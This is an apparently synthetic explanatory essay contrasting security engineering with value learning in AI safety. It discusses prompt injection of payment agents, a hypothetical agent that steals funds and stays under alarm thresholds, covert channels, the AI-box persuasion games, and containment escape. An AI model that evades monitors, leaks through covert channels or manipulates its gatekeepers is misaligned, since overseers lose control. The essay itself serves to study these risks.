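# Security engineering and value learning in AI safety: how the two approaches parted and where they meet again

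## What does it mean to see AI risk as a security problem, or as a problem of values?

AI safety is the study of how artificial intelligence could cause serious harm and how to prevent it. Researchers who take the security framing approach AI risk as they would other security problems, by assuming an adversary and limiting what it can reach or do. Researchers who take the value-learning framing think the main difficulty is inside the AI, in getting it to acquire and pursue the goals people want it to have. Both views had supporters in the 2010s, but value learning came to dominate under the name "alignment", which means making an AI system try to do what its developers or users intend.

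The difference has come to matter more in practice as agents have spread. Agents are AI systems that take actions over many steps, such as running code or sending messages. An agent with access to a bank account can lose money, and whoever investigates the loss has to work out what kind of failure caused it.

### Noise and tampering

Engineers distinguish safety from security mostly by intent. Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, explain the difference with a message m that Alice sends to Bob over a noisy line. Alice attaches a checksum, S = CRC(m), which is a short number computed from the message with a public formula. Bob applies the same formula to the message he receives, m′, and compares the result with S. If noise has changed the message, the two numbers almost certainly differ.

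Now suppose Eve controls the line and alters the message on purpose. The formula is public, so she computes the checksum of her own version and sends both, and Bob's check passes. To stop Eve, Alice needs a message authentication code, S = MAC(m, k), where k is a secret key that only she and Bob hold. Eve can still change m, but without k she can't produce the matching S.

A 32-bit checksum misses roughly one random corruption in four billion, which is good enough for most purposes. That rate doesn't apply to an attacker, who deliberately looks for a corruption that passes. The main habit of thought that security engineers bring to AI is to ask whether any input at all would break the system, given what an attacker knows. They care much less about how often ordinary inputs break it.

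Lin and colleagues draw the same contrast. They define AI safety as avoiding unintended harmful outcomes despite uncertainty about inputs, goals, training data or conditions of use, and AI security as withstanding intentional attacks on a system's data, algorithms or operations. A self-driving car may be safe in ordinary traffic and still be open to remote hacking. If a hack makes it crash, the security failure becomes a safety failure. "AI safety" is often used more loosely as a name for the whole field, and the 2025 International AI Safety Report, as Lin and colleagues point out, counts malicious use as a safety matter.

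### Threat models and least privilege

Security work starts from a threat model, a statement of what to protect, from whom, and what the attacker can do. The thing of value is the asset, and the adversary is whoever or whatever threatens it. A vulnerability is a weakness the adversary can exploit, and an attack is the act of exploiting it. The *Threat Modeling Guide* (2026), a draft from the web standards body W3C, calls for a diagram of the system and its data flows, a list of what could go wrong, and a response to each threat, which may be to accept it.

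Banks are a good example of the security approach. Anderson (2020), in *What Is Security Engineering?*, names a bank's own staff, rather than outsiders, as the main threat to its bookkeeping system. Banks fire about one per cent of branch staff each year, mostly for petty dishonesty. The defences are old. Every debit needs a matching credit, so staff can move money inside the bank but can't create it. Large transfers typically need two people to authorise them. Alarms look for unusual patterns, and employees must take regular holidays during which they have no access to the systems. These controls don't depend on banks succeeding in hiring honest people, though banks presumably try to do that too.

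Two of the underlying principles go back to Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 tutorial, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. Levchenko (2017) reproduces the page listing them in *Principles*, a set of computer-security course slides. Least privilege means giving every program and user only the access the job requires. Saltzer and Schroeder justified it chiefly as a way to limit the damage from an accident or error, so the original reason for this standard security principle had little to do with attackers. Separation of privilege means requiring two keys, held separately, to unlock a mechanism, so that no single "accident, deception, or breach of trust" is enough to compromise what the mechanism protects.

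### Limiting what an AI can do, or shaping what it wants

The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished the two approaches to AI in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. His subject was the "control problem", which *Bostrom on Superintelligence (6)* (Danaher, 2014) describes as the problem facing the engineers who create a superintelligence or its precursor. Bostrom compared it to the principal-agent problem in economics, in which a sponsor wants an employee to carry out the sponsor's wishes. AI adds a further version, in which a developer wants the same of the AI.

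Bostrom sorted the possible answers into two groups. An entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Motivation selection method*, puts the division briefly: motivation selection influences what the AI wants to do, and capability control restricts what it can do. The reading-group summary *Superintelligence 13* lists the main forms of capability control:

- Boxing keeps interaction between the AI and the outside world to a minimum.
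- Incentive methods arrange the AI's surroundings so that cooperating is in its interest.
- Stunting limits the AI's abilities or the information it receives.
- Tripwires are tests, run without the AI's knowledge, that shut it down if it crosses some boundary.

Developers could shape an AI's motives by writing down its goals directly or by giving it modest ambitions. They could also give it a procedure for working out what to value, or start with a creature whose motives are already good and make it smarter.

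A security engineer would recognise most of the capability-control list. Boxing, for instance, is close to what Saltzer and Schroeder called confinement, which means letting a borrowed program use data while ensuring that it cannot release them. The value-learning framing belongs to the motivation side, although learning values from people is only one of several ways to select motives.

The security framing does not match Bostrom's capability control exactly. Bostrom was asking how to control the AI, so his scheme has no obvious place for an outsider who hijacks an obedient one. Security engineers worry about such attackers all the time, so the security framing also includes protecting the AI itself from them.

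Bostrom did not present the two groups of methods as rivals. In a passage that *Superintelligence 14* reproduces, he asks which set of methods best suits a given situation, rather than which single method is best. *Superintelligence 13* records a standing doubt about relying on capability control alone, which is that boxing a superintelligence only buys time until someone less careful builds one without a box. It also gives the reply that a constrained AI might be useful enough to help bring about a more stable situation. Which framing looks more promising to a researcher depends largely on how much weight they give each of these arguments.

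The word "control" has caused much confusion because its meaning has changed. Bostrom's control problem covered both groups of methods, but in texts from about 2016, "AI control" usually meant what researchers now call alignment. In *AI "safety" vs "control" vs "alignment"* (November 2016), Paul Christiano, a leading researcher on the problem, used "control" for getting an AI to try to do the right thing and "alignment" for building systems that share human values. Around 2017, after others objected to "control", he began using "alignment" for getting an AI to try to do what its operator wants. He deliberately left secure boxes out of that definition. More recently, researchers have revived "AI control" to mean monitoring and restricting a system that may be acting against its operators. A paper on "AI control" is therefore probably about the AI's motives if it dates from 2016, and about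 what to do when those motives are bad if it dates from 2024.

### One wrong payment, three causes

Suppose a firm uses an AI agent to pay its suppliers. The agent reads the shared inbox, matches invoices to orders, and can send money from the firm's bank account. The firm owes a supplier $40,000, and the agent sends the money to someone else's account. The bank's records show the amount, the time and the firm's valid credentials.

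Agents that spend their users' money are ordinary by now. Google has a payment protocol for them, and Fortune reported in *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) that it records the information each participant saw, for use in disputes. Those records could help establish what the agent read before it paid, but they would not settle why it acted, because at least three explanations are consistent with the same bank statement.

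**A badly stated goal.** The manager told the agent to leave no invoice overdue. The supplier's usual account rejected the transfer, so the agent found another account number in a two-year-old email and used that. The invoice dropped off the overdue list, which was all the manager had asked for. Bostrom called this perverse instantiation, where a system achieves its stated goal in an unexpected and bad way. His well-known example is an AI told to make as many paperclips as possible, which turns the Earth into a paperclip factory. Wording the goal more precisely helps less than one might expect. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) retells his version in which the AI must make exactly one million paperclips and then shut down. The AI can never be quite sure of its count, so it keeps counting and still has a reason to take over the planet, now to check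 the count.

An email in the inbox contained text, invisible to a human reader, stating that the supplier had changed banks and instructing the agent to pay the new account. The agent obeyed as if its employer had written the text. This is called prompt injection, and criminals have tried it. *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) describes fake invoices from October 2026 that carried invisible instructions for email-reading agents. In direct tests on payment agents, researchers at Cornell Tech and Yale tricked the agents into transferring users' funds, according to *Researchers Trick AI Agents Into Transferring User Funds* (PYMNTS, 2026).

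**The agent may be pursuing its own goal.** In this case, training left it with a goal that nobody chose, and money helps it reach that goal. Perhaps the account pays for computing time that the agent can use, and the agent recorded the transfer under the supplier's name. Burden and colleagues trace this worry to Stephen Omohundro, who argued that goal-seeking systems would tend to acquire resources and preserve themselves, since both help with almost any goal. Nobody outside the firm was involved in the payment, and the manager's instructions may have been good.

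A security engineer would notice the hidden instruction at once. Anyone can write to the inbox, and text in the inbox can trigger a payment, so a stranger has a path to the asset. The firm can apply familiar remedies: confirm changes of bank details through a separate channel (authentication), restrict the agent to a list of approved accounts (least privilege), and require a second person to approve large sums.

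A researcher from the value-learning side first notices the badly stated goal. No one broke in, and the agent followed the firm's instruction, which left out something the manager cared about but hadn't thought to mention. A list of approved accounts would have stopped this particular payment, but the agent could still pay disputed invoices or invoices for goods that never arrived, because paying them also clears the overdue list.

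The agent with its own aim is harder to place. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, define accidents as unintended and harmful behaviour that may emerge from poor design. Read literally, the definition covers this case, since the developers intended no theft. But people usually expect an accident to stay put while they fix it. If the firm sets an alarm at $10,000, an agent that is after the money has a reason to send $9,900. It behaves like Eve, and a safeguard whose designer had only noise in mind will fail against it as the checksum failed. (An agent with a badly stated goal might dodge the alarm too, if the alarm kept invoices on the overdue list. The boundary between the two cases is not sharp.)

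Security engineers use the term "insider threat" for harm from someone who already has legitimate access, such as a dishonest bank clerk. The payment agent is in a similar position. Alice's keyed code works because Eve lacks the key, but the firm gave the payment agent a key so that it could do its job. The agent's order to the bank therefore carries a valid code, which correctly shows that the order came from the agent and that nobody altered it on the way. Anderson calls a person in this position "trusted but not trustworthy". The person is trusted because their failure can break the security policy, and not trustworthy because they do fail.

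Definitions based on intent don't settle the question, because it is unclear whose intent should count. Lin and colleagues classify "misaligned objectives" as a safety problem and list "malicious insiders" among security adversaries. The payment agent could fit either category. W3C's broader vocabulary allows for an adversary even when no specific person or entity is behind the threat.

In January 2026 the US standards agency, NIST, asked for advice on securing AI agents. Its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) sets out three sources of risk: adversarial attacks such as hidden instructions or poisoned training data, models with planted backdoors, and uncompromised models whose behaviour still threatens security, such as those that game their specifications or otherwise pursue misaligned objectives. In its announcement NIST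 said that models of this third kind can cause harm "even in the absence of adversarial inputs". NIST therefore treats all three explanations of the wrong payment as security risks. It lists least privilege among the measures that organisations already use.

The two-key rule is also a reasonable response to all three, since they correspond rather well to the accident, the deception and the breach of trust that Saltzer and Schroeder had in mind in 1975. The rule depends on the second key-holder having something independent to check. A manager who approves payments from a summary the agent wrote adds little protection against an agent whose goal is to get the payment through.

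The firm would struggle to fill in the part of the threat model that covers the agent's motivations. W3C treats understanding a threat actor's motivations as essential to modelling the threat correctly. A dishonest clerk wants money and fears dismissal or prison, and the bank can plan around both. If an agent's aim came out of training, the firm may not know what that aim is or whether anything would deter the agent, so the security engineer can't finish the threat model without asking what the agent wants.

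## What did the early security programme propose?

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, came to AI risk from computer security, where he had worked on distinguishing a website's human visitors from bots. *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity* (Yampolskiy and Spellchecker, 2016) reports that he coined the phrase "Artificial Intelligence Safety Engineering" in 2010 and presented the idea at a conference the following year. (The second author, credited as M. S. Spellchecker of Microsoft, appears to be a joke.) In the talk's title, he called machine ethics "a wrong approach". Machine ethics, the study of how to give machines moral principles, was then the field in which academics usually addressed worries about AI behaviour.

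In 2012 Yampolskiy expanded the talk into an article, *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence*, with Joshua Fox, a research associate at the Singularity Institute. They complained that most papers on machine ethics did little more than argue over which school of ethics to install, and that these papers discussed machines no smarter than people. Yampolskiy and Fox doubted that rules would hold, since a machine much smarter than its makers could find a way round them. They had the same doubt about rewards and punishments, which keep most bank clerks honest, because a sufficiently powerful AI could evade monitoring, resist punishment and do without anything people had to offer.

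Yampolskiy and Fox discussed confining an AI but called it a stopgap. They thought safety depended mainly on the AI's goals, writing that "the AI must want to cooperate". They wanted a system that would keep human-friendly values through thousands of generations of redesigning itself, with each generation producing a proof of its safety for outsiders to check. Their article, which set out "AI safety engineering", therefore shared its central aim with the value-learning framing and added the security engineer's requirement for evidence.

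Yampolskiy and Fox knew the proof would be hard. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, implies that a consistent formal system can't in general prove its own soundness. An AI that reasons within such a system therefore has trouble proving that a successor reasoning the same way will only reach true conclusions. They took some comfort in the idea that the AI would itself help to preserve its goals, because an agent whose goals change is less likely to achieve the old ones. But that helps only if the goals were right to begin with, since an AI with bad goals would have the same reason to preserve them.

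Until someone solved this, they wanted review boards, like those for medical research, to decide whether a project might lead to general AI. The boards could supervise such projects, limit their funding, or ban them partially or completely.

### Four research questions

Security and values still sat comfortably together in the best-known research agenda of the period. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, which AI Magazine published in 2015, drew on a conference held that year. They divided the technical work according to the ways in which an AI system can fail:

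- Verification asks "Did I build the system right?", meaning whether the system provably satisfies its formal requirements.
- Validity asks "Did I build the right system?", because a system can meet its requirements and still do things nobody wants.
- Security asks how to stop unauthorised people from manipulating the system on purpose.
- Control asks whether people can still fix a system that they built wrong, once it is running.

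An accompanying open letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), listed computer security and formal methods among the fields the work would need. People from both approaches signed it, including Yampolskiy as well as Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and Paul Christiano, who all worked on giving AI the right goals.

The agenda describes a verification result as a guarantee of the form "if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the system's behaviour satisfies requirements ψ". It guarantees nothing where φ is false, and it has little value where ψ is the wrong requirement, which can happen without an attacker. For ordinary software, φ mostly describes the computer, which engineers know well, but for a delivery robot it has to describe the street, which they know less well.

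Systems that learn are harder still. The available guarantees are that, with probability at least 1 − δ, a learned rule will be wrong on at most a fraction ε of cases. Russell and colleagues point out that most such results assume unrealistically simple settings, in which each case is drawn independently from the same source as the training data, and that even then they need enormous samples. The assumption about the source would worry a security engineer most, because an attacker, like Eve, will pick cases from the fraction ε where the rule fails.

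In the long-term part of the agenda, the methods that became central to alignment appear under validity and control. Validity includes inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system infers someone's preferences from their behaviour, and control includes corrigibility, the property of not resisting correction or shutdown. Russell and colleagues treat security as the fallback, suggesting containers for AI systems "if the problems of validity and control are not solved".

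Russell and colleagues then add that defending against attacks from "within" a system, as well as from outsiders, would raise interesting questions for computer security. They suggest anomaly detectors and automated tools that search for exploitable flaws. This short passage describes the AI itself as a possible insider threat, years before AI agents had access to bank accounts. Russell and colleagues are unsure whether progress in AI would make security easier or harder overall. AI-based attacks might be extremely effective, and systems would grow more complex, but better low-level software might make well-defended systems much harder to break.

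### Working out where an output came from

Much of Yampolskiy's technical work was on authentication, or checking who or what a message, command or output comes from. He and his colleagues developed "artimetrics", which identifies software agents, robots and virtual avatars, much as biometrics identifies people. Yampolskiy and Fox recommended training in artimetrics for the experts who would review AI systems, because it starts from the assumption that an agent may be disguising itself.

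*AI-Complete CAPTCHAs as Zero Knowledge Proofs* (Yampolskiy, 2012) makes a stranger proposal, for an inventor who has built a human-level AI in a garage and wants the credit without letting anyone see it. It borrows from zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method for convincing someone that a statement is true without revealing the proof. The inventor's system has to solve a vast number of CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep out automated visitors. If the puzzles would take people 50 billion hours and the answers come back within an hour, the world's seven billion people can't have produced them. Nobody could mark that many answers either, so graders check a random sample. If one answer in a hundred were wrong, a grader who checked 500 would miss every wrong one with probability 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7 per cent.

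The test protects the inventor from thieves and governments but does not protect anyone from the AI. It is also outdated, because one of the suggested puzzles was to describe random images, which anyone can now pay to have a commercial model do.

The harder problem is to take an output and work out which program made it. Yampolskiy (2016), in *On the Origin of Samples*, was mostly interested in telling engineered organisms from evolved ones, but his argument applies to anything that one can write as a string of bits. Suppose an investigator has an output x and two suspects, programs A and B. By Bayes' rule,

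P(A | x) / P(B | x) = [P(x | A) / P(x | B)] × [P(A) / P(B)].

If B can imitate A so well that it is just as likely to produce x, the first ratio on the right is 1 and the investigator learns nothing from x about which program produced it. Yampolskiy argued that a program with unlimited computing power can imitate any pattern that another program can produce, so the attribution problem has no general solution and investigators have to settle for probabilities. Real programs have limited resources, and attribution can work well in practice. But the result favours a clever imitator, which is the case that matters for security.

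Yampolskiy allowed an exception for someone who can watch the program run. Deliberate marks such as watermarks and signatures also help. A keyed code like Alice's stops Eve from impersonating her by copying her style, unless Eve has the key. But the code only identifies programs whose owners agreed to sign their output, and malware writers have no reason to agree.

Machines that deal with strangers need a way to decide how far to trust them, and Russell and colleagues recommended research on how machines could compute trust and reputation for themselves. In a simple version, a machine counts s good dealings and f bad ones with a partner, and estimates the chance that the next will go well as (s + 1)/(s + f + 2). After 98 good dealings and no bad ones, the estimate is 99 per cent. The weakness is that a partner can earn trust through dealings where little is at stake. An AI payment agent could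 handle small invoices honestly for a year and then steal the first large one. Yampolskiy and Fox saw a similar danger in AI systems that display a benevolent character. They argued that if a system gets better at deceiving people than at giving them evidence they can check, the appearance of benevolence does more harm than good.

### Many AIs, limited powers

A reputation score is less dangerous when other safeguards back it up. In *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, a 2017 Foresight Institute paper, Peterson, Miller and Duettmann treat a complex system as a network of entities, either people or programs, that make requests of one another. The entity making a request can use six techniques to keep the other's decisions in line with what the requester wants. The table applies these techniques to the firm that uses an AI agent to pay its suppliers.

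| Technique | Form it takes | Use with the payment agent |
|---|---|---|
| Select the agent | Admission control | Use only models that pass the firm's own tests |
| Inspect its internals | Static analysis | Examine the agent's code before running it |
| Limit its actions | Least privilege | Allow payments only to approved accounts |
| Explain the request | Abstraction design | Spell out what to do with disputed invoices |
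| Reward cooperation | Incentives | Hard to use without knowing what the agent wants |
| Monitor the effects | Reputation feedback | Compare payments with the suppliers' own records |

Peterson and colleagues expected each technique to have gaps and wanted the others to cover them. They favoured capability-based security, which dates from the 1960s, for limiting actions. On an ordinary computer, a program often runs with all the permissions of the person who started it, so a game can read that person's tax returns. In a capability system, a program can use a file or network connection only if it holds an unforgeable token for that item.

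They thought such techniques were mostly good enough already and that the problem was lack of adoption. They argued that a security mechanism that costs even 3 per cent more than the insecure alternative is very unlikely to spread. Replacing the world's software outright was not feasible, so they hoped to develop secure systems alongside the existing ones until people could switch, as personal computers had developed alongside mainframes.

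The same paper applies this thinking to the future of AI as a whole. Nick Bostrom and Yudkowsky wanted to ensure that the first superintelligence had the right goals. Peterson and colleagues objected that this amounted to designing a perfect dictator and would require settling moral questions that people have disputed for thousands of years. They preferred many AI systems, working for different owners and keeping each other in check. Their model was the US Constitution, whose framers aimed mainly to avoid tyranny and accepted some gridlock to do so.

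Whether this could work depends on how evenly power is spread. The economist Robin Hanson had argued in 2009 that people needn't care much what robots want, so long as the robots respect a shared law. Yampolskiy and Fox replied that such a law would do little to restrain a single intelligence more powerful than the state that enforces it. Peterson and colleagues needed a world without such an intelligence, yet they agreed with Bostrom that one system was more likely to take over suddenly than many were to rise gradually. They argued that anyone able to give the first system the right goal should also be able to stop it taking over alone, and should use that ability to spread the technology among many parties. That may be right, but it assumes that preventing a takeover is no harder than giving a system the right goal, and nobody had shown how to do either.

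Checks and balances also tend to protect people who have something to bargain with. Peterson and colleagues expected human skills to have little or no economic value once AI surpassed them, so they proposed giving everyone alive on a chosen day an equal, tradeable share of the unclaimed resources of space.

### The zero-attack standard

By 2016 Yampolskiy had become much more pessimistic. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker propose a "Fundamental Theorem of Security", according to which every security system will eventually fail. They support it with a long list of picked locks, emptied bank vaults, prison escapes and hacked computers. They point out that laws, education, religion and punishment have never made human beings reliably safe. Yampolskiy also used this fact to argue against value learning.

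Yampolskiy and Spellchecker then compare cybersecurity with AI safety. They argue that when ordinary software or narrow AI (a system built for one kind of task) fails, the damage is usually tolerable and the defenders get another chance. In their view, a single failure of a superintelligent system could be catastrophic and leave nobody able to try again. Cybersecurity therefore aims to reduce the number of successful attacks, while AI safety has to prevent all of them. No security system achieves that, so they expect confinement and similar measures only to delay a failure. They also see no prospect of enforcing a ban on general AI, and argue that narrow AI could provide most of the benefits anyway.

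The "theorem" is a generalisation from history, and the mathematics doesn't quite support it, because an imperfect system needn't eventually fail. If each attack independently succeeds with probability p, the chance that n attacks all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at one in 10,000 and 10,000 attacks, that chance is about 37 per cent, and it shrinks towards zero as the attacks continue. But this assumes that p stays the same. If the defenders start with a 1 per cent risk of a breach in the first year and halve the risk every year after that, the yearly risks add up to 2 per cent, so the system has at least a 98 per cent chance of never failing. Defenders may not be able to keep halving the risk, however, if their opponent is also getting smarter.

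The zero standard depends even more on the premise that a single failure is final. Banks lose money to fraud every year and stay in business. Peterson and colleagues describe how hackers exploited a known bug to take about $60 million from the DAO, an early investment program on the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. Over the objections of purists, the participants reversed the loss by changing the platform's software so that, in the new version, the theft had never happened. Where recovery is possible, it makes sense to weigh the cost of preventing one more breach against the cost of repairing it, and the best number of breaches is rarely zero.

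If a failure would kill everyone, it could not be repaired afterwards, so the acceptable risk becomes tiny. Even then, the standard should apply to catastrophes rather than to every successful attack, because an AI that gets past one safeguard may still face others. Peterson and colleagues cite Yampolskiy's claim that perfect security may be unattainable, and reply that well-chosen techniques can make a system very strong even if each one is breakable alone. Three safeguards that each fail once in a hundred times would all fail together once in a million times if their failures are independent. But a capable adversary will look for a single trick that defeats all three, and if there is one, the figure is back to one in a hundred.

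So the zero standard holds for a system that could not recover from a single breach, and Yampolskiy and Spellchecker apply it only to superintelligence. They admit that telling narrow projects from potentially general ones is an open problem, so a developer can't be sure when the stricter standard begins. Their more durable point concerns how security engineers learn, which is by watching their defences break. They are right that this method is useless against a failure that nobody survives.

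### Machine-checked proofs, from seL4 to 2026

A mathematical proof is one defence that people can trust without first seeing it broken. Formal verification proves that a program behaves correctly on every input the proof covers, not only on the inputs someone tested. Peterson and colleagues stressed that this kind of security doesn't depend on the attacker's intelligence. Even a superintelligence can't find an input that crashes a program if no such input exists.

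Both they and Russell and colleagues pointed to seL4, an operating-system kernel (the core program that controls everything else on a computer). Its developers proved in 2009 that the kernel matches a formal specification, and it later withstood a full-scale trial attack that, according to Peterson and colleagues, no other software had survived. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) puts the proof at about 20 person-years of work and 200,000 lines. CompCert, a verified compiler, took about three person-years and 42,000 lines. Because verification took so much work, hardly anyone did it.

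Kleppmann argued in *Prediction* (2025) that AI would change the economics. A language model may write nonsense, but a proof checker rejects any invalid proof and the model has to try again. The checker is a small program that people have verified separately, so nobody has to trust the model's competence or motives to accept its proof. This is close to ideal for a security engineer, because the untrusted model does the work and the trusted checker only has to check it.

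This changed within a year. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), published in October, describes how its model Claude, working with the verification company Theorem, proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests software by running it on generated inputs. Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) reports the total length of the proofs as 180 million lines. The method was to turn existing tests into formal specifications, which Claude then had to prove for all inputs up to a set size. *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), from the Russian technology site OpenNET, reports about 600,000 lines of proof for a program of 18,000 machine instructions. Claude also found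 and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that the earlier testing had missed.

The total is 900 times the length of the seL4 proof, but the two are not really comparable, because most of Claude's proofs establish something more modest. The seL4 proof shows that the kernel does what its specification says. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes in detail what most of Claude's proofs show. In the terms of the 2015 agenda, the assumptions φ are that the program starts from one of 239 entry points, receives less than 64 megabytes of input, and runs on a computer that matches a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor and the Linux operating system. The requirement ψ is that the program exits normally, with no crash, memory error or failed internal check. A program could satisfy all this and still return the wrong answer. In at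 least one case, Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's code for the zlib compression format conforms to the published standard.

Even the modest property is worth having, because memory errors include Heartbleed, a flaw in widely used encryption software that Russell and colleagues gave in 2015 as an example of what verified systems could prevent. Most servers use x86, a more complicated processor design than RISC-V, but proofs have begun to cover x86 programs too. A week after Anthropic's announcement, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presented a machine-checked proof covering the whole run of an x86 program under Linux. Like Claude's proofs, it applies to the compiled program, so it doesn't rely on the compiler being free of bugs.

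A gap between φ and the real world is harder to close. Peterson and colleagues warned that seL4's security assumes an accurate model of the hardware, and that a manufacturer could build a secret trap door into a chip, which no proof about the software would reveal. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is enthusiastic about verification but takes little comfort from hearing that a system is "formally verified", because such systems can still have bugs and people use the phrase to mean many different things. Proofs have also become easier to produce, and Tolmach and Klaus (2026), who work for a verification company, argue in *The proof is in the spec* that the bottleneck has moved to writing the specification and choosing the model and its assumptions.

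The payment agent reads invoices from strangers. A proof like Claude's could show that no malformed file will crash the library that opens the invoices or corrupt its memory. But the hidden sentence telling the agent to pay a different account is well-formed text, so the verified library will pass it to the agent intact. To rule out the wrong payment, someone would have to prove a theorem about the agent itself, with a φ that describes everything suppliers and criminals might send it and a ψ that states which payments the firm would want.

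## Can a container hold an AI that wants to get out?

Containment means running a program so that it can affect or send information to the outside world only through permitted channels. In principle it works whatever the program is trying to do, so it avoids much of the work of proving that an agent will behave well. Computer scientists studied the problem long before anyone applied it to advanced AI.

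### Lampson's confinement problem

Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, considered a customer who runs someone else's program, which he called a service, on private data. The service can injure the customer by not performing as advertised, or by leaking the data to its owner. Lampson set bad performance aside. He saw no general technical solution to it short of certifying the program, and a cheated customer at least has the wrong answers as evidence. A leak generally leaves no sign. He wanted a way to run any program at all so that it could not leak, and he sorted the possible leaks by the channel they use:

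- Storage channels are places, such as files, where the service can write something that another program reads later.
- Legitimate channels are outputs that the service is supposed to produce, such as its bill. A service that chooses the amount can encode information in it.
- Covert channels were never meant to carry information at all. The load on the machine is one, because other programs can notice when it changes.

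Lampson pointed out that a suitable code can get a message reliably through a noisy covert channel however small the sender's effect on it, so long as the effect isn't zero. If a listener guesses each transmitted bit correctly with probability p, the channel's capacity is 1 − H(p) bits per attempt, where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). With p = 0.51, barely better than chance, the capacity is about 0.0003 bits per attempt, so one reliable bit takes roughly 3,500 attempts. At a thousand attempts a second, the channel could carry about 25,000 bits a day, or a page of text.

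Lampson called total isolation, in which the confined program may not call any other program, "quite impractical". Programs depend on the supervisor, the part of the operating system that hands out files, memory and processor time, and some leaks run through those services. He proposed instead to confine every program that the confined one calls, except those the customer trusts. The customer has to trust the supervisor, because nobody can confine it.

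A trustworthy supervisor must block every channel, and Lampson doubted that anyone could rigorously identify them all in a system of even moderate complexity. His rule was that the customer decides what goes into the legitimate and covert channels. For example, the customer can work out the bill from a published price list, and the supervisor can slow the program down so that its effect on the machine follows a set pattern. If that slows the program too much, the customer can accept some leakage and limit its rate.

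### From private data to superintelligence

The philosopher David Chalmers raised a similar problem for AI in 2010. He imagined developing advanced AI inside a simulated world from which nothing could leak, and studying it there before deciding whether to give it access to ours. He called this the "leakproof singularity" (the singularity is a runaway growth of machine intelligence). He rejected the idea almost at once, because an AI that nobody can observe is useless, and observing it lets information out. A superintelligence that understood human psychology could work out what to show its observers to get them to release it.

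Chalmers concluded that developers would also have to stop information about people from leaking into the container, and that even then a superintelligence that wanted to escape would almost certainly succeed. He still recommended virtual worlds for early and weaker systems.

Yampolskiy (2011), in *Leakproofing the singularity*, took up Chalmers's problem and defined an AI version of confinement. He proposed a protocol that might delay harm from the AI while letting people benefit from it. People would ask only "safe questions" with a narrow range of possible answers, because open-ended answers leave room for manipulation. He also thought an AI should never leave the box. Chalmers replied that someone would probably build an unconfined AI eventually, and that it would be better if the first one were benign.

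Lampson's framework fits AI imperfectly. In his problem, the service's owner is outside, expecting the stolen data, and knows where to look for it. A boxed AI may have no accomplice, so it would have to recruit one, and the most obvious candidate is whoever reads its answers. Those answers pass through a legitimate channel, and Lampson's rule is that the customer decides what goes into such channels. That rule works for a bill, but it would defeat the purpose of an AI that is supposed to tell people things they don't know.

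### The AI-box role-plays

Eliezer Yudkowsky had already tried to show that the person reading the answers was the weak point. Some people told him they could always refuse to release a boxed AI, whatever it said. In 2002 he offered to play the AI against such people in a text conversation of at least two hours, and to pay them if he failed to get out. He played Nathan Russell in March for $10 and David McFadzean in July for $20. Both let him out, according to *AI in a box*, a forum discussion of the games.

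The players never published the conversations. Yudkowsky's rules allow them to reveal only the outcome unless both agree to say more. He chose this rule because he expected people who read the winning argument to insist that it wouldn't have worked on them. But the secrecy prevents anyone from finding out whether the argument would have worked on them, or from checking that he followed his own rules.

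Yampolskiy criticised the role-plays as unscientific and explicitly designed to show that confinement is impossible. He had a point about the design. Under the rules that Yudkowsky wrote down after the second game, the gatekeeper must keep talking for the agreed time and may not consult friends. If the gatekeeper demands a cure for cancer, the AI player can announce that it has supplied one. A single gatekeeper also has sole power to open the box, which is more power than a bank would give one clerk. Yudkowsky suggested versions with a committee of gatekeepers but left them for others to try.

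Other rules make the game harder for the AI. It wins only if the gatekeeper knowingly and voluntarily releases it. Tricking the gatekeeper doesn't count, and neither does persuading the gatekeeper to accept a design that a real AI could use to free itself. A real AI could try both.

If the players were honest, Yudkowsky's two wins are strong evidence against the claim that no gatekeeper would ever give in. But two games are too few to estimate how often gatekeepers would do so. If his chance of success in each game had been 22 per cent, he would have won both about one time in 20. The stakes were also tiny, and the gatekeepers knew they were talking to a man who could do no harm if they let him out. Yudkowsky called the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

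Later games haven't settled much. In *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, Tuxedage reports one win as the AI and one as the gatekeeper, and finds Yudkowsky's rules lacking in several ways. *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* is an anonymous account by a gatekeeper who gave in. The public record is a poor sample of the games played, because players choose which games to write up, and a winning AI player who wants to use the same approach again has a reason to keep it secret.

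### What a container has to do

Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2016), in *The AGI Containment Problem*, treated building the box as an engineering project. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people at most cognitive tasks. They thought the role-plays suggested that people shouldn't hold two-way conversations with an untrusted AI above some level of intelligence. But their main concern was testing, because developers have to run a new system to find out whether it is safe, and running it may be dangerous.

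One example is an AI trained to get a high score at Super Mario Brothers. Human players have found bugs that let them skip levels or set the score directly. An AI that pursues only the score would treat such a bug as part of the game. If a bug in the surrounding software allowed a still higher score, the AI would have the same reason to use it, and could end up outside the game without ever having had a goal of escaping.

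Babcock and colleagues set six requirements for a container:

- It blocks unintended inputs and outputs.
- It protects log files and debugging information, so that developers see what the AI really computed.
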